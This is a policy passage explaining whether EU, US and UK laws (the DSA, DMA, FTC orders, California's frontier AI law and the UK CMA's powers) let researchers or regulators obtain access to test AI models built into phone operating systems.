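The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. These platforms include Apple's App Store and Google Play. The right doesn't cover a phone's operating system or the model inside it, because the law concerns services that spread information to the public or search the web. Extending the right to system models would provide less data than one might expect, since the vendor often has no record of requests to hand over.

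The Digital Markets Act requires Apple, Google and Microsoft to give other companies' products the same access to operating-system features that their own products have. A rival messaging app might use this requirement to seek access to the summarizing function that Apple reserves for its notifications, and an evaluator could then test that function through the app. But the duty exists to protect competition, so a researcher without a competing product can't invoke it.

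No US federal law seems to let a regulator evaluate a system model as the European Commission can. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions, and in 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Google's parent company and others. California's law on frontier AI requires safety reports from some developers, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 400 times the estimate for Apple's 2025 model.

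The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can't compel access. The UK's competition regulator has more power over phones because in October 2025 it gave Apple and Google a special status that lets it demand information and set rules on access to their mobile systems. As in the EU, researchers would benefit only if those rules happened to open a feature that an app could test.
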